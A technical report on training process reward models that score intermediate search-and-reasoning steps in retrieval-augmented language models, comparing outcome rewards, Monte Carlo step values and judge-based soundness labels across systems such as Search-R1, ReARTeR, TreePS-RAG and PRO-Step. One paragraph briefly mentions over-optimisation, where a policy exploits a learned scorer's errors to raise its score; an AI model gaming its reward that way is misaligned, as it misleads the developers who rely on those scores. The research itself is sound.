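# Training reward models that score intermediate reasoning steps in retrieval-augmented language models

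## How models that search and reason are trained

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages from an outside collection, such as Wikipedia or the web. The basic system searches once, using the question as the query, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. The passages supply facts that the model never learned or that have changed since its training.

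One search is often not enough to answer a question. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, a model may need to get the director's name from the film's page and then search for that person's birthplace. Researchers call such questions multi-hop because the answer takes facts from more than one document. To handle them, researchers have built systems in which the model writes its own queries, reads the results, and then searches again or answers, an approach known as agentic RAG or agentic search.

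Developers usually train these systems only on whether the final answer is right. In newer work, they also score the intermediate steps, often with a second model called a process reward model (PRM). The potential benefit of these scores depends on how training works without them.

### The search loop

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) define the loop formally in *TREEPS-RAG*. At each step the model writes a piece of reasoning and then either searches or answers. After a search, the retriever (the program that matches queries to documents) returns the few passages that fit best. The model writes its next step using the question and everything that has followed it, and the loop ends when the model answers or reaches a step limit. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. A step is a part of the trajectory that can receive its own score, usually a piece of reasoning and the search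 or answer that follows it.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instructs the model to put its reasoning between "think" tags, its queries between "search" tags and its final answer between "answer" tags. When the model writes a closing search tag, the software pauses it, runs the query and inserts the results between "information" tags. The table condenses one of the paper's trajectories, in which the model has to find the city and state where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born.

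| Tag | Source of the text | Content, condensed |
|---|---|---|
| think | model | The singer's birthplace is needed |
| search | model | Curious fragrance information |
| information | retriever | Curious is a Britney Spears perfume |
| think | model | Next, where Britney Spears was born |
| search | model | Britney Spears birthplace |
| information | retriever | Her birthplace is McComb, Mississippi |
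| think | model | Which city and state is that? |
| search | model | McComb, Mississippi location |
| information | retriever | McComb is a city in Pike County, Mississippi |
| think | model | The earlier search already gave the state |
| answer | model | McComb, Mississippi |

A comparison model trained to reason without a search engine identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston. The third search in the table is a little odd because the second set of passages already contained the answer. Jin and colleagues interpret it as self-verification, but it could equally be a wasted query. The training signal is the same either way because the answer is right.

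### Rewards, advantages and three training methods

The language model being trained is called the policy. It generates attempts to answer a question, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make text from high-scoring attempts more probable. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a step reward is given for a single step by either a trained model or a simple rule.

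Training algorithms rarely use the raw reward, because one more success on a question that the policy nearly always gets right carries little information. They instead compute an advantage, which is how much better a trajectory or step scored than a baseline, such as the average of other attempts. The update makes text with a positive advantage more probable and text with a negative advantage less probable, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage.

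*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes its baseline from a value function, a second network that learns to predict future reward. PPO also limits each update. Once the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) has moved in the favoured direction by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, moving it further brings no gain. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the best version with this limit averaged a normalised score of 0.82, while the version with no limit averaged −0.39 and did worse than an untrained policy on one task.

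Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. It drops the value function and has the policy attempt the same question several times. With $r_i$ as the reward of attempt $i$, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

and every token in the attempt receives that same number. This saves training another copy of the model as a forecaster, though GRPO often runs with far more samples per question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, Search-R1 five.

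Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train the policy on preference pairs, each made of two alternative texts from the same starting point with one marked as better. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{R(b)}{R(w)}\right)$$

where $b$ is the better text and $w$ the worse one. $R$ is the probability that the policy gives a text after the shared beginning, divided by the probability that a frozen reference copy gives it. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant that governs how far the policy may drift from the copy. Lowering the loss makes the better text more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov and colleagues worked with whole responses that people had ranked. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*,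 apply the same loss to pairs of single steps, which is how DPO enters the study of step scores.

### Search-R1

Search-R1 is the usual example of training on the outcome reward alone, and *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) takes it as the canonical example of agentic search. Its reward is exact match (EM): 1 if the final answer is identical to the reference answer, 0 if not. The model gets no bonus for using the tags correctly, because it followed the format well enough without one. Jin and colleagues also avoided trained reward models, citing the extra computation they require and the sensitivity of large-scale reinforcement learning to the form of the reward. The prompt explains the tags, tells the model to reason whenever it receives new information and to search if it lacks some knowledge, and leaves the rest of the strategy open. *ReSearch* (2025), a parallel system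 trained with GRPO, also gives the policy no worked reasoning to imitate.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The retriever searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returned three passages per search, and the policy could take at most four actions. If the policy wrote neither a query nor an answer, the software inserted a line telling it to rethink. The best 7-billion-parameter version reached an average EM of 43.1% across seven test sets, compared with 30.4% for ordinary single-search RAG using the same retriever and 27.6% for a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason without searching. The policy also searched more often as training went on, although the reward function had no term for searching. Rewarding only final correctness can therefore teach a model to search usefully, and any argument for step scores has to account for this result.

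The choice of algorithm also mattered. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed in long runs, while PPO stayed stable. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter base model, PPO reached 43.1% and GRPO 35.0%. Starting from the instruction-tuned version, GRPO did slightly better, with 39.6% to PPO's 38.5%. The eight-point gap on the base model arose without any change in the reward, which is a reason for care when comparing systems that differ in both reward and algorithm.

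In Search-R1, Jin and colleagues mask retrieved text out of the training loss, a technique that recurs in later systems. A trajectory mixes text that the policy wrote with text that the retriever inserted, and the standard PPO and GRPO losses run over every token. Without masking, a right answer would train the policy to reproduce the Wikipedia passages in the trajectory and a wrong answer would train it not to, neither of which has anything to do with searching well. With masking, only the policy's own tokens count in the loss. The passages stay in the model's input, so they still affect what it writes next.

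Masking raised the average EM of the 7-billion-parameter model from 34.3% to 43.1%, and that of the 3-billion-parameter model from 26.2% to 30.3%. The smaller model did slightly better without masking on two of the seven test sets, so the improvement that the paper calls consistent holds for both averages but not for every test set.

### Scores and test sets

If the reference answer is "Norway", then "Kingdom of Norway" gets an EM score of 0. Most papers therefore also report F1, which, like EM, is computed only from the answer, but measures word overlap. Precision ($P$) is the share of words in the given answer that also appear in the reference, recall ($R$) is the share of reference words that appear in the given answer, and F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. "Kingdom of Norway" has a precision of one third and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.5.

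Research on step scores often uses the same five test sets. PopQA contains single-hop questions, which can be answered from one document. The other four contain multi-hop questions.

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write 112,779 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, mostly in linked pairs. A typical question depends on a bridge entity, which the question describes but doesn't name. To find out when the singer of Radiohead was born, a reader must first find out that the singer is Thom Yorke. The workers also marked the sentences that support each answer. Not every question needs two documents. Yang and colleagues set aside 18,089 mostly single-hop questions as easy training material, and later analyses found many more that a model could answer without combining documents.

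Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) created 2WikiMultiHopQA partly in response to that weakness. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, they generated 192,606 questions from templates and Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. For a bridge question, the first page must mention the bridge entity but not contain the answer. Film directors appear often, as in a question that asks whether the directors of two films come from the same country. Each question comes with its chain of facts, such as film–director–birthplace, in machine-readable form.

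*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) goes further in blocking shortcuts. It combines single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. According to *ConRAG* (2026), it keeps a combination only if each later part requires the answer to the part before it. Of the 2,417 answerable questions in the validation set, 1,252 have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four. A model limited to single-hop reasoning scores 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets.

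The fifth set, Bamboogle, is also multi-hop. The best 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 reached an EM of 45.7% on PopQA, 43.3% on HotpotQA, 43.2% on Bamboogle, 38.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 19.6% on MuSiQue. An average over the five sets can therefore hide large differences between them.

HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue all record which facts lead to the answer. An EM reward makes no use of that record.

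### Three attempts at one question

An invented example shows what the outcome reward leaves out. The policy makes three attempts to answer the question "In which country was the director of this film born?" The correct answer is Norway.

| Trajectory | What happens | Answer | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds the director, then the director's country of birth | Norway | 1 |
| B | Mistakes the producer for the director; the producer is also Norwegian | Norway | 1 |
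| C | Finds the right director, repeats a search, misreads the page | Sweden | 0 |

B is a flawed-but-correct trajectory, meaning that it reaches the right answer through at least one unsound step. It receives the same reward as A. C receives no reward, although its first step was as good as A's.

GRPO computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the mean reward, two thirds, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.47. A and B therefore each receive an advantage of about 0.71, and C receives about −1.41. Since every token in an attempt shares its advantage, the update makes B's confusion of producer and director more probable. It also makes C's correct identification of the director less probable, which is worse than giving it no credit. Zhang and colleagues write that training treats the steps "as if they were equally responsible for the terminal outcome".

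PPO has the same problem under Search-R1's settings, where the advantage at any point is essentially the final reward minus the value function's prediction at that point. C's final reward is 0, so its first step gets a negative advantage whenever the prediction at the start is above zero.

Much of this averages out over many attempts. Finding the right director usually leads to the right answer, so across thousands of trajectories that step receives more reward than penalty. Confusing producer and director usually leads to a wrong answer, so that habit becomes less common as training continues. This is presumably why Search-R1 works as well as it does. But averaging takes many attempts, and it corrects only errors that usually lead to a wrong answer. An unsound step that seldom changes the answer can persist through training indefinitely.

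A process reward model offers a more direct remedy. It receives the question and the trajectory so far and scores the latest step, either with a number or with a verdict and a written reason. The idea came from mathematical reasoning, where Kim and colleagues credit Lightman and colleagues with first showing that checking each step independently improves results. Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM later automated the labelling by sampling completions from a given step, called rollouts, to see how they end. *DeepSeekMath* tried step rewards with GRPO, and on two mathematics benchmarks a small model trained that way beat one rewarded only at the end.

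Steps are easier to score in mathematics, because a line of algebra contains most of what a checker needs. A search step also depends on passages that may be irrelevant, incomplete or about the wrong person, and a later query can make up for an earlier bad one, so it is less clear what a step's score should measure. B's first step names the wrong person but still leads to Norway, so it would score well on progress toward the right answer and badly on the quality of its reasoning.

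## Scoring a step by its chance of leading to the right answer

A widely used way to score a step is by how often it leads to the right answer. The step value is the chance that a trajectory continued from that step ends correctly. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, write it as

$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_{\le t})$$

where $x$ is the question and $s_{\le t}$ is the trajectory up to and including step $t$. In a search system this includes the retrieved passages. The value describes everything so far, so even a pointless search has a high value if the passages already in hand contain the answer.

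### Estimating the value from rollouts

Developers cannot observe $q_t$ directly, so they fix the trajectory up to step $t$, let a language model finish it $N$ times, and count the $K$ rollouts that reach the reference answer. They then estimate $q_t$ as $K/N$. This is a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a probability by repeated random sampling, and it requires no information beyond the reference answer.

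In trajectory B from the film example, the policy mistakes the producer for the director. Suppose the developers sample five rollouts from that step. Three look up the producer's birthplace and answer "Norway". One rereads the film's page, finds the real director and also answers "Norway". The last misreads a page and answers "Denmark". Four of the five rollouts reach the right answer, and the one that corrected the mistake counts the same as the three that relied on it. The estimated value is therefore 0.8, and any rule that requires a majority of successes labels the mistaken step good.

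Trajectory C does better under this method than under the outcome reward. Its first step found the right director, and if four of five rollouts from there end in "Norway", that step also gets 0.8, even though C itself ended in "Sweden". Step values can therefore stop training from penalising a good early step for a later error, but they don't fix the problem with trajectory B.

An estimate from five rollouts is also imprecise. A step with a true value of 0.6 will produce two or fewer successes about 32% of the time, and a majority rule will then label it bad. Li and colleagues object to training a scorer on $K/N$ as though it were exact. Their scorer predicts a mean value $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which indicates how reliable the prediction is. The standard deviation of the predicted value is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)}$, so for a score of 0.8 it is about 0.16 when $\kappa$ is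 5 and 0.06 when $\kappa$ is 50. Trained on 16 rollouts per step, this scorer picked the best of 16 candidate solutions more accurately than a standard scorer, by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points depending on the base model. This method addresses only sampling error. A thousand rollouts from B's mistaken step would give a very precise estimate, but that estimate could still be 0.8.

### How ReARTeR trains its scorer

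In *ReARTeR*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on step values for retrieval-augmented reasoning. Each step in their system consists of a sub-question, a decision whether to search, any retrieved passage, and a thought. They drew 200 training questions from each of five datasets and had the system attempt each question five times. They counted an attempt as right if its output contained the reference answer.

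Ordinary Monte Carlo labelling had given most questions high scores throughout and the hardest questions only zeros. Neither kind of question helps a scorer learn to tell good steps from bad ones, so the researchers sorted the questions by how many of the five attempts succeeded.

| Right answers out of five | Treatment of the question |
|---|---|
| Five | Discard it |
| One to four | Keep it and label its steps |
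| None | Let a stronger model, GPT-4o, try; keep the question only if some of its attempts succeed and some fail |

Sun and colleagues labeled the steps with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed for mathematics in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. The algorithm uses binary search to look for the first error in a faulty solution. It samples rollouts from the solution's midpoint. If at least one reaches the right answer, it assumes the first half is correct and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this until a single step remains. It also stores the rollouts in a tree and starts further searches from them, so each question yields many examples. ReARTeR's training set has 167,716 examples from 1,000 questions.

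Each example contains the trajectory so far, the latest step and the share of successful rollouts from that point. The label $y$ is 1 if the share exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so with five rollouts a step needs three successes. The PRM, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter reward model, outputs a score $R$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-\left[\,y \log R + (1-y)\log(1-R)\,\right]$$

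averaged over the examples. B's mistaken step carries the label 1. A scorer that gave it 0.2, perhaps because the passage names somebody else as director, would incur a loss of 1.61. One that gave it 0.9 would incur 0.11. On this example, the training pushes the scorer away from noticing the mistake.

The binary search and the final label also use different standards. The search treats a step as correct if one rollout in five succeeds, but the final label for that step is 0. In mathematics, the lower standard seems to work better. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried cut-offs from one to seven successes in eight and found that their scorers got worse as the cut-off rose. They recommend calling a step correct if any rollout from it succeeds. A higher cut-off may still make sense for search tasks, where a policy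 can guess a short answer such as a country more easily than the result of a long calculation, but ReARTeR's experiments did not compare cut-offs.

The full procedure gave better answers than ordinary Monte Carlo labels in all 16 comparisons, which covered two language models, four datasets and two measures of accuracy. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 5.8 points. Many were small for test sets of at most 500 questions, but their consistency is encouraging. The comparisons measured only final answers, so they don't show whether the scorer became better at recognising a bad step.

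### Why early steps get less accurate scores

Sun and colleagues found that their PRM's predictions were less accurate for the first three steps than for later ones, which they call early-step bias. They attribute it to the greater randomness that follows an early step. After the first step of the film question, the PRM has to predict whether the next query will bring up the right page and whether the policy will read it correctly. Just before the final answer, the PRM can check whether the retrieved passages contain the birthplace.

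Their correction lets the system look ahead while it is answering a question. It simulates the next step, scores it, and moves the current score part of the way toward the new one:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\,(r_{t+1} - r_t)$$

Suppose a first step scores 0.4, the simulated next step scores 0.8, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The corrected score is 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.6. ReARTeR therefore keeps the step, since it only rewrites steps that score 0.5 or less, using feedback from a second model that explains low scores. The simulation runs for up to three steps and stops sooner if the change between scores falls below 0.05.

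The formula comes from temporal-difference learning, a method that uses later predictions to correct earlier ones. It relies on the fact that a step's true value equals the average value of the steps that could follow it, weighted by how likely the policy is to take them. The corrections would average out to zero if the scorer were perfect, but they give an imperfect scorer information it lacked when it scored the earlier step.

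However, a single simulated step is only one sample from that average. If a good first step scores 0.7 but the simulation produces a clumsy query that scores 0.2, the corrected score is 0.45, and the system rewrites the first step unnecessarily. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this error but also weakens the correction. Removing the look-ahead lowered accuracy in 15 of 16 comparisons, usually by about one percentage point, or five questions in a test set of 500.

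### ReasonRAG's search tree

ReARTeR's labels train a scorer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, skip the scorer and turn step values directly into preference pairs for DPO. Their system, ReasonRAG, explores possible trajectories with Monte Carlo tree search. The question is the root of the tree, each node is a possible next step, and each round does three things:

1. Starting at the root, the algorithm moves down to a promising node. It favours high values but adds a bonus for nodes that it has seldom visited, so that it doesn't keep returning to the first path that worked.
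2. It samples a new step from there, which can be a query, a piece of evidence extracted from the retrieved passages, or an answer.
3. It scores the new step and updates the values of all the steps above it.

The value formula includes a preference for short trajectories:

$$Q_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\alpha^{n_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the F1 score of the answer that rollout $i$ reaches, $n_i$ is the number of steps in the whole trajectory, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to ReARTeR's) is a decay factor of at most 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, a perfect answer scores 0.73 after three steps and 0.59 after five. Two alternative steps from the same point form a preference pair if their values differ by at least 0.01. The final dataset has 13,289 pairs from 4,603 questions.

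The minimum gap is so small that a pair can consist of two equally sound steps, one of which leads to a slightly longer trajectory. Such pairs discourage wasted searches, but they also discourage searches made to confirm an answer, like the third query in the Search-R1 example about Britney Spears's birthplace. Confirmation adds a step, and the formula rewards it only if it changes the result.

The paper's main text describes $v_i$ as the outcome of simulated rollouts, but according to its appendix, running them was too slow. For unfinished trajectories, Zhang and colleagues instead ask a language model that can see the reference answer to rate the trajectory so far. They instruct the model to be "extremely harsh" and to consider every flaw as well as whether the reasoning leads to the right answer. The score therefore combines step value with a judgment of the content.

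One of the paper's examples shows how far the mixture can be from step value. The question is which of two films, *Il Coraggio* or *Shark Monroe*, had the director who died later. In its first step, the policy generates a query for the director of *Il Coraggio* and extracts the correct name. The judge gives this step 15, apparently out of 100, mainly because the trajectory has not yet covered the other film or any dates of death. Another example, a complete trajectory that starts with the same query and evidence, reaches the right answer and scores 88. As an estimate of the chance of success, 15 looks much too low. Penalizing a trajectory for being unfinished is another way for early steps to get inaccurate scores. Since DPO compares steps from the same point, some of this error may cancel out when the two alternatives are equally incomplete.

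### TreePS-RAG's live rollouts

Zhang and colleagues, whose definition of the search loop opened this report, built the third system, TreePS-RAG, without a PRM or a judge. During training, the policy builds a new tree for each question. The value of a node is the average exact match of all the finished trajectories below it.

An unrestricted tree would soon grow too large to compute, so the system limits it to roughly eight new steps at each depth and a maximum depth of four. It samples eight first steps and keeps two, then samples four continuations of each and again keeps two, and so on. To avoid keeping near-duplicates, it compares the passages that the queries retrieved. If two queries retrieve three passages each and share two of them, they have four distinct passages between them, so their overlap is 2/4. The system groups similar queries and keeps one from each group. It always keeps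 steps that give an answer, as the ends of finished trajectories.

The values then become advantages for reinforcement learning:

$$A(n) = \frac{2V(n) - V(\text{root}) - V(\text{parent})}{\sqrt{L(n)}}$$

$V$ is a node's value and $L(n)$ is the number of finished trajectories below it. The numerator adds two comparisons of the node's value, one with the question's overall success rate and one with the previous step's value. The denominator reduces the weight of early steps because they appear in many trajectories.

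Suppose half of all trajectories in a tree for the film question end correctly. Three of the four finished trajectories below C's first step, finding the director, are right, so its value is 0.75 and its advantage is (1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. If C's final step, the misreading, follows directly from it, that step has a value of 0 and an advantage of 0 − 0.5 − 0.75 = −1.25. GRPO penalised both steps, but here the correct first step gets a positive advantage. However, if B's producer step also leads to "Norway" three times out of four, it receives the same 0.25 as the correct identification of the director.

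The estimates rest on few trajectories. If no branch answers early, a first step leads to about four completed trajectories, a second step to two and a third step to only one. A larger tree, with up to nine branches per node and three survivors, raised average EM from 49.0% to 49.5%, although the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell by a point. The authors attribute the average gain to less noisy estimates, but its small size suggests that sampling noise was not a large obstacle, at least at this scale.

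The way a tree chooses where to branch can also bias its values. Some systems branch at steps to which the policy assigned a low probability. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, point out that such a step was selected for its low probability, while its newly sampled siblings were not. If improbable steps tend to end badly, the selected step will on average look worse than its siblings for a reason unrelated to the question being answered. Fu and colleagues estimate how the selection score relates to success and adjust the selected branch's value accordingly. Together with two changes to how the tree branches, this improved on an earlier tree method by 1.3 points on multi-hop questions and 1.1 on single-hop ones with one 8-billion-parameter model. TreePS-RAG filters by the diversity of retrieved passages, which avoids this problem but could introduce a similar one if unusual queries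 succeed less often.

### What the labels cost

A rollout in mathematics only requires generating text, but in a search system it also requires running more queries and reading more passages. Rollouts from early steps are the longest. The table compares the work each method requires for a five-step trajectory with five rollouts per estimate, except for TreePS-RAG, which is shown with its own settings.

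| Method | Cost of the labels | What remains after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts from every step | 25 rollouts per trajectory | A reusable scorer |
| Binary search, as in ReARTeR | Up to 15 rollouts to find one error, after five initial attempts at the question | A reusable scorer |
| ReasonRAG | One judge call per new unfinished step, in place of rollouts | A reusable set of preference pairs |
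| TreePS-RAG | About 32 sampled steps per question, as many as eight ordinary four-step attempts | Only the trained policy |

Binary search saves fewer rollouts here than in mathematics. For a solution of $M$ steps with $k$ rollouts per check, it needs about $k \log_2 M$ rollouts instead of $kM$. This cuts rollouts about tenfold at 64 steps, but ReARTeR allows at most five steps.

TreePS-RAG's labels need almost no extra computation, because GRPO has to sample a group of attempts anyway and the tree arranges them so that they share beginnings. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same argument for search agents in general, because shared beginnings allow more rollouts within a fixed budget and the branching supplies the step-level signal. The drawback is that the values become outdated whenever the policy is updated. ReARTeR generates its labels once, and its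 scorer can also choose among candidate steps when the system is in use, which TreePS-RAG cannot do.

### Repairs, luck and the model that continues

A step's value depends on which model writes the text that follows it. Zhang and colleagues tested this indirectly in the TreePS-RAG paper by taking trajectories in which one model had failed, removing the final answer and letting another model continue. In one case, the question was whether *Splash* or *Christopher Robin* had more writers, and the trajectory so far had established only that *Splash* had two. Search-R1 guessed from a passage about musicians and got it wrong. TreePS-RAG rewrote the query, found that *Christopher Robin* had three writers and answered correctly. Both models continued from the same trajectory, so any difference in its value came from the model that continued it.

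Across the datasets, TreePS-RAG correctly answered more of the questions Search-R1 got wrong than Search-R1 did of the questions TreePS-RAG got wrong. The authors take this as evidence of better reasoning, but TreePS-RAG was the stronger model, so the questions it got wrong probably included the harder ones.

This dependence matters because labels often come from a model other than the one in training. ReARTeR's hardest questions carry labels from GPT-4o's rollouts, so a score of 0.6 on those questions means something different from a 0.6 elsewhere in the same dataset. GPT-4o also generated ReasonRAG's trajectories. When TreePS-RAG used ReasonRAG's pairs to train a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the results were less competitive than with the original Qwen2.5 model. TreePS-RAG suggests that a difference in how often the models search may explain this. Given ReasonRAG's opening prompt, Qwen3-8B answered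 nearly 80% of PopQA questions without searching, while Qwen2.5 did so for only about 3%.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, argue that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues from it. They compared Monte Carlo labels with human judgements of mathematical steps, counting a step as correct if any rollout from it reached the right answer. Across the seven models used to generate rollouts, the labels matched the human judgements on only 61% to 67% of steps. Using a stronger model did not solve the problem, since a general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, slightly below a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

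Some of the disagreement came from rollouts that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step in question. When Xie and colleagues used a language model to find these rollouts and stopped counting them as successes, agreement rose for all seven models, to as much as 71%. Kim and colleagues keep labelling the steps after a bad one, which earlier PRM methods discard, because a search system can recover from a bad step. Recovery also makes binary search less reliable, since the search can pass over a wrong but repairable step and select the later point at which the policy stopped recovering.

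Luck is harder to filter out because nothing in the rollout corrects the error. The problem is worst when there are few possible answers. One of ReARTeR's training sets, StrategyQA, consists of yes-or-no questions. If a step contributes nothing and the policy then guesses, each rollout has a 50% chance of success. The chance of at least three successes in five is also 50%, so half of such steps would be labeled "good".

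Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team compared three kinds of step labels in mathematics. They trained one PRM on Monte Carlo labels and another on a language model's verdicts, using the same 860,000 solutions for both, and a third on a smaller set of human labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution, the Monte Carlo version had the lowest F1 score (here a measure of how well a scorer both finds errors and clears correct solutions). When the scorers instead picked one of eight solutions and were judged on its final answer, the order was reversed and the Monte Carlo version came first.

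| Source of the labels | Finding the first error (F1) | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo rollouts | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote among the eight solutions beat all three, at 66.2%. But the pattern is what one would expect if Monte Carlo labels teach a scorer to predict outcomes. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues therefore call such a scorer a value model and use the term PRM only for one that judges whether the current step is correct.

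They also looked at solutions that, like B, contained an error but reached the right answer. A scorer trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels, which come from rollouts, caught the error in 3.8% of these cases on average. One trained on human labels caught it in 38.2%. The two training sets contain different problems, which may explain part of this tenfold gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

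### The case for step value

Step value is still the right quantity for some purposes. A developer who wants more right answers should care how a step affects the chance of getting one, and a mistake that the policy reliably repairs barely lowers that chance. Penalising such mistakes heavily could even train the policy to avoid queries that might fail. Step value also depends on the model that continues from the step, which is appropriate when that model is the policy itself, as in TreePS-RAG, because the aim is to find out which steps work for that policy.

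Luck can also be partly offset by averaging over many attempts, as with outcome rewards. A PRM trained on thousands of trajectories would tend to learn that naming the wrong person makes a right answer less likely, and it might score B's step well below the label B received. The Qwen results suggest that this averaging has limits, because the Monte Carlo scorer was still poor at finding errors after training on hundreds of thousands of examples.

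A reference answer is enough to label every step, so the method needs no annotators and no judge whose mistakes would enter the data. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the estimate stays tied to the final target. This also offers some protection against over-optimisation, in which the policy raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. A policy can learn to write steps that a judge scores highly, but it can raise a value computed from live rollouts only by reaching more right answers, even if some of them come by luck. A PRM trained on past rollouts offers less protection, because the policy can exploit its errors as it can those of any learned scorer.

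Rollouts can also be used to check a language-model judge. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions for which their rollouts and their judge located the error in the same place, about 40% of the total. A PRM trained on these solutions found errors much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. *ProRAG* (2026) combines the two methods differently for retrieval, using tree search to generate alternative steps and GPT-4o to choose between them based on their logic.

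## Scoring a step by its logic and its support in the evidence

A step is sound if it follows logically from the earlier steps and the retrieved passages support its claims, regardless of how the trajectory ends. In trajectory B, the policy mistakes the producer for the director, although the film's page names someone else as director. That step is unsound, even though four of the five rollouts from it reached "Norway". The first step in trajectory C takes the right director from the page, so it is sound despite the later misreading that led to "Sweden".

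A sound step can also have a low value. If no page in the collection gives the director's birthplace, correctly identifying the director will rarely lead to the right answer. Unlike step value, soundness does not depend on which model writes the rest of the trajectory.

Human labels suggest that a trajectory's outcome often doesn't match the soundness of its steps. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label every step of 250 trajectories on HotpotQA questions as correct, neutral or incorrect. The experts labeled 14.0% of the steps in successful trajectories incorrect and 25.5% of the steps in failed trajectories correct. An outcome reward tends to reinforce those incorrect steps and discourage those correct ones.

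Counting right answers cannot measure whether a step is sound, so labeling a step requires reading it along with the passages. A language model usually does this, because there are tens of thousands of steps to label.

### How PRO-Step labels and scores steps

For PRO-Step, Kim and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each of 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. After discarding unfinished attempts, they had 31,728 left, containing 109,664 steps. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, then labelled each step "good" or "bad" and gave a reason for the label.

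Under the instructions, the labeller marks a step as bad unless it makes a verifiable contribution toward answering the question, so a step that adds no information is bad. The labeller must not use its own knowledge, so a true claim counts as a hallucination if the passages don't support it. The instructions give the details in six criteria.

| Criterion | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Entities and relations | Keeps people, places and relations straight | Misidentifies an entity, reverses a relation or drifts |
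| Search | Specific query, relevant results, or a new strategy after a failure | Vague query, irrelevant results or a repeat of a failed attempt |
| Reasoning | Extracts useful information or identifies a concrete gap | Restates, repeats or invents |
| Answer | Specific and derivable from the passages | Empty, uncertain, contradicted by the passages or dependent on an unsupported leap |
| Recovery | Tries a meaningfully different search after a failure | Answers as if the failure had not happened |
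| Overconfidence | – | Answers without an earlier successful search |

B's first step fails the first criterion. Its final step should fail too, because the passages show only that the producer is Norwegian. C's first step passes, but its repeated search is bad because it adds nothing, even though it contains no false claim. PRO-Step therefore labels both wasteful and unsound steps "bad", and the label alone doesn't show which problem a step has.

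The written reasons help with this. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to produce a reason $v_t$ first and a verdict $r_t$ second, by minimising

$$-\left[\log \pi(v_t \mid x, s_{\le t}) + \log \pi(r_t \mid x, s_{\le t}, v_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the scorer gives to a text. The first term trains it to reproduce the labeller's explanation, and the second trains it to reach the labeller's verdict once it has that explanation. Writing the reason first gives the model room to compare a claim with the passages before it commits itself. It also gives a person something to check.

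### Labelling after an error

Kim and colleagues label the whole trajectory, including the steps after an error. In a calculation, a mistake carries through to later lines, but B's policy could still issue a new query and find the real director. Without labels for the steps after an error, the scorer would have no examples of a good recovery to train on.

Some of these later steps are hard to classify. After naming the wrong person, B's policy searches for that person's birthplace. The query is specific, it returns a relevant page, and the policy reads the page correctly, but the search has nothing to do with the question. The step would arguably pass PRO-Step's search criterion but could fail its entity criterion for drift.

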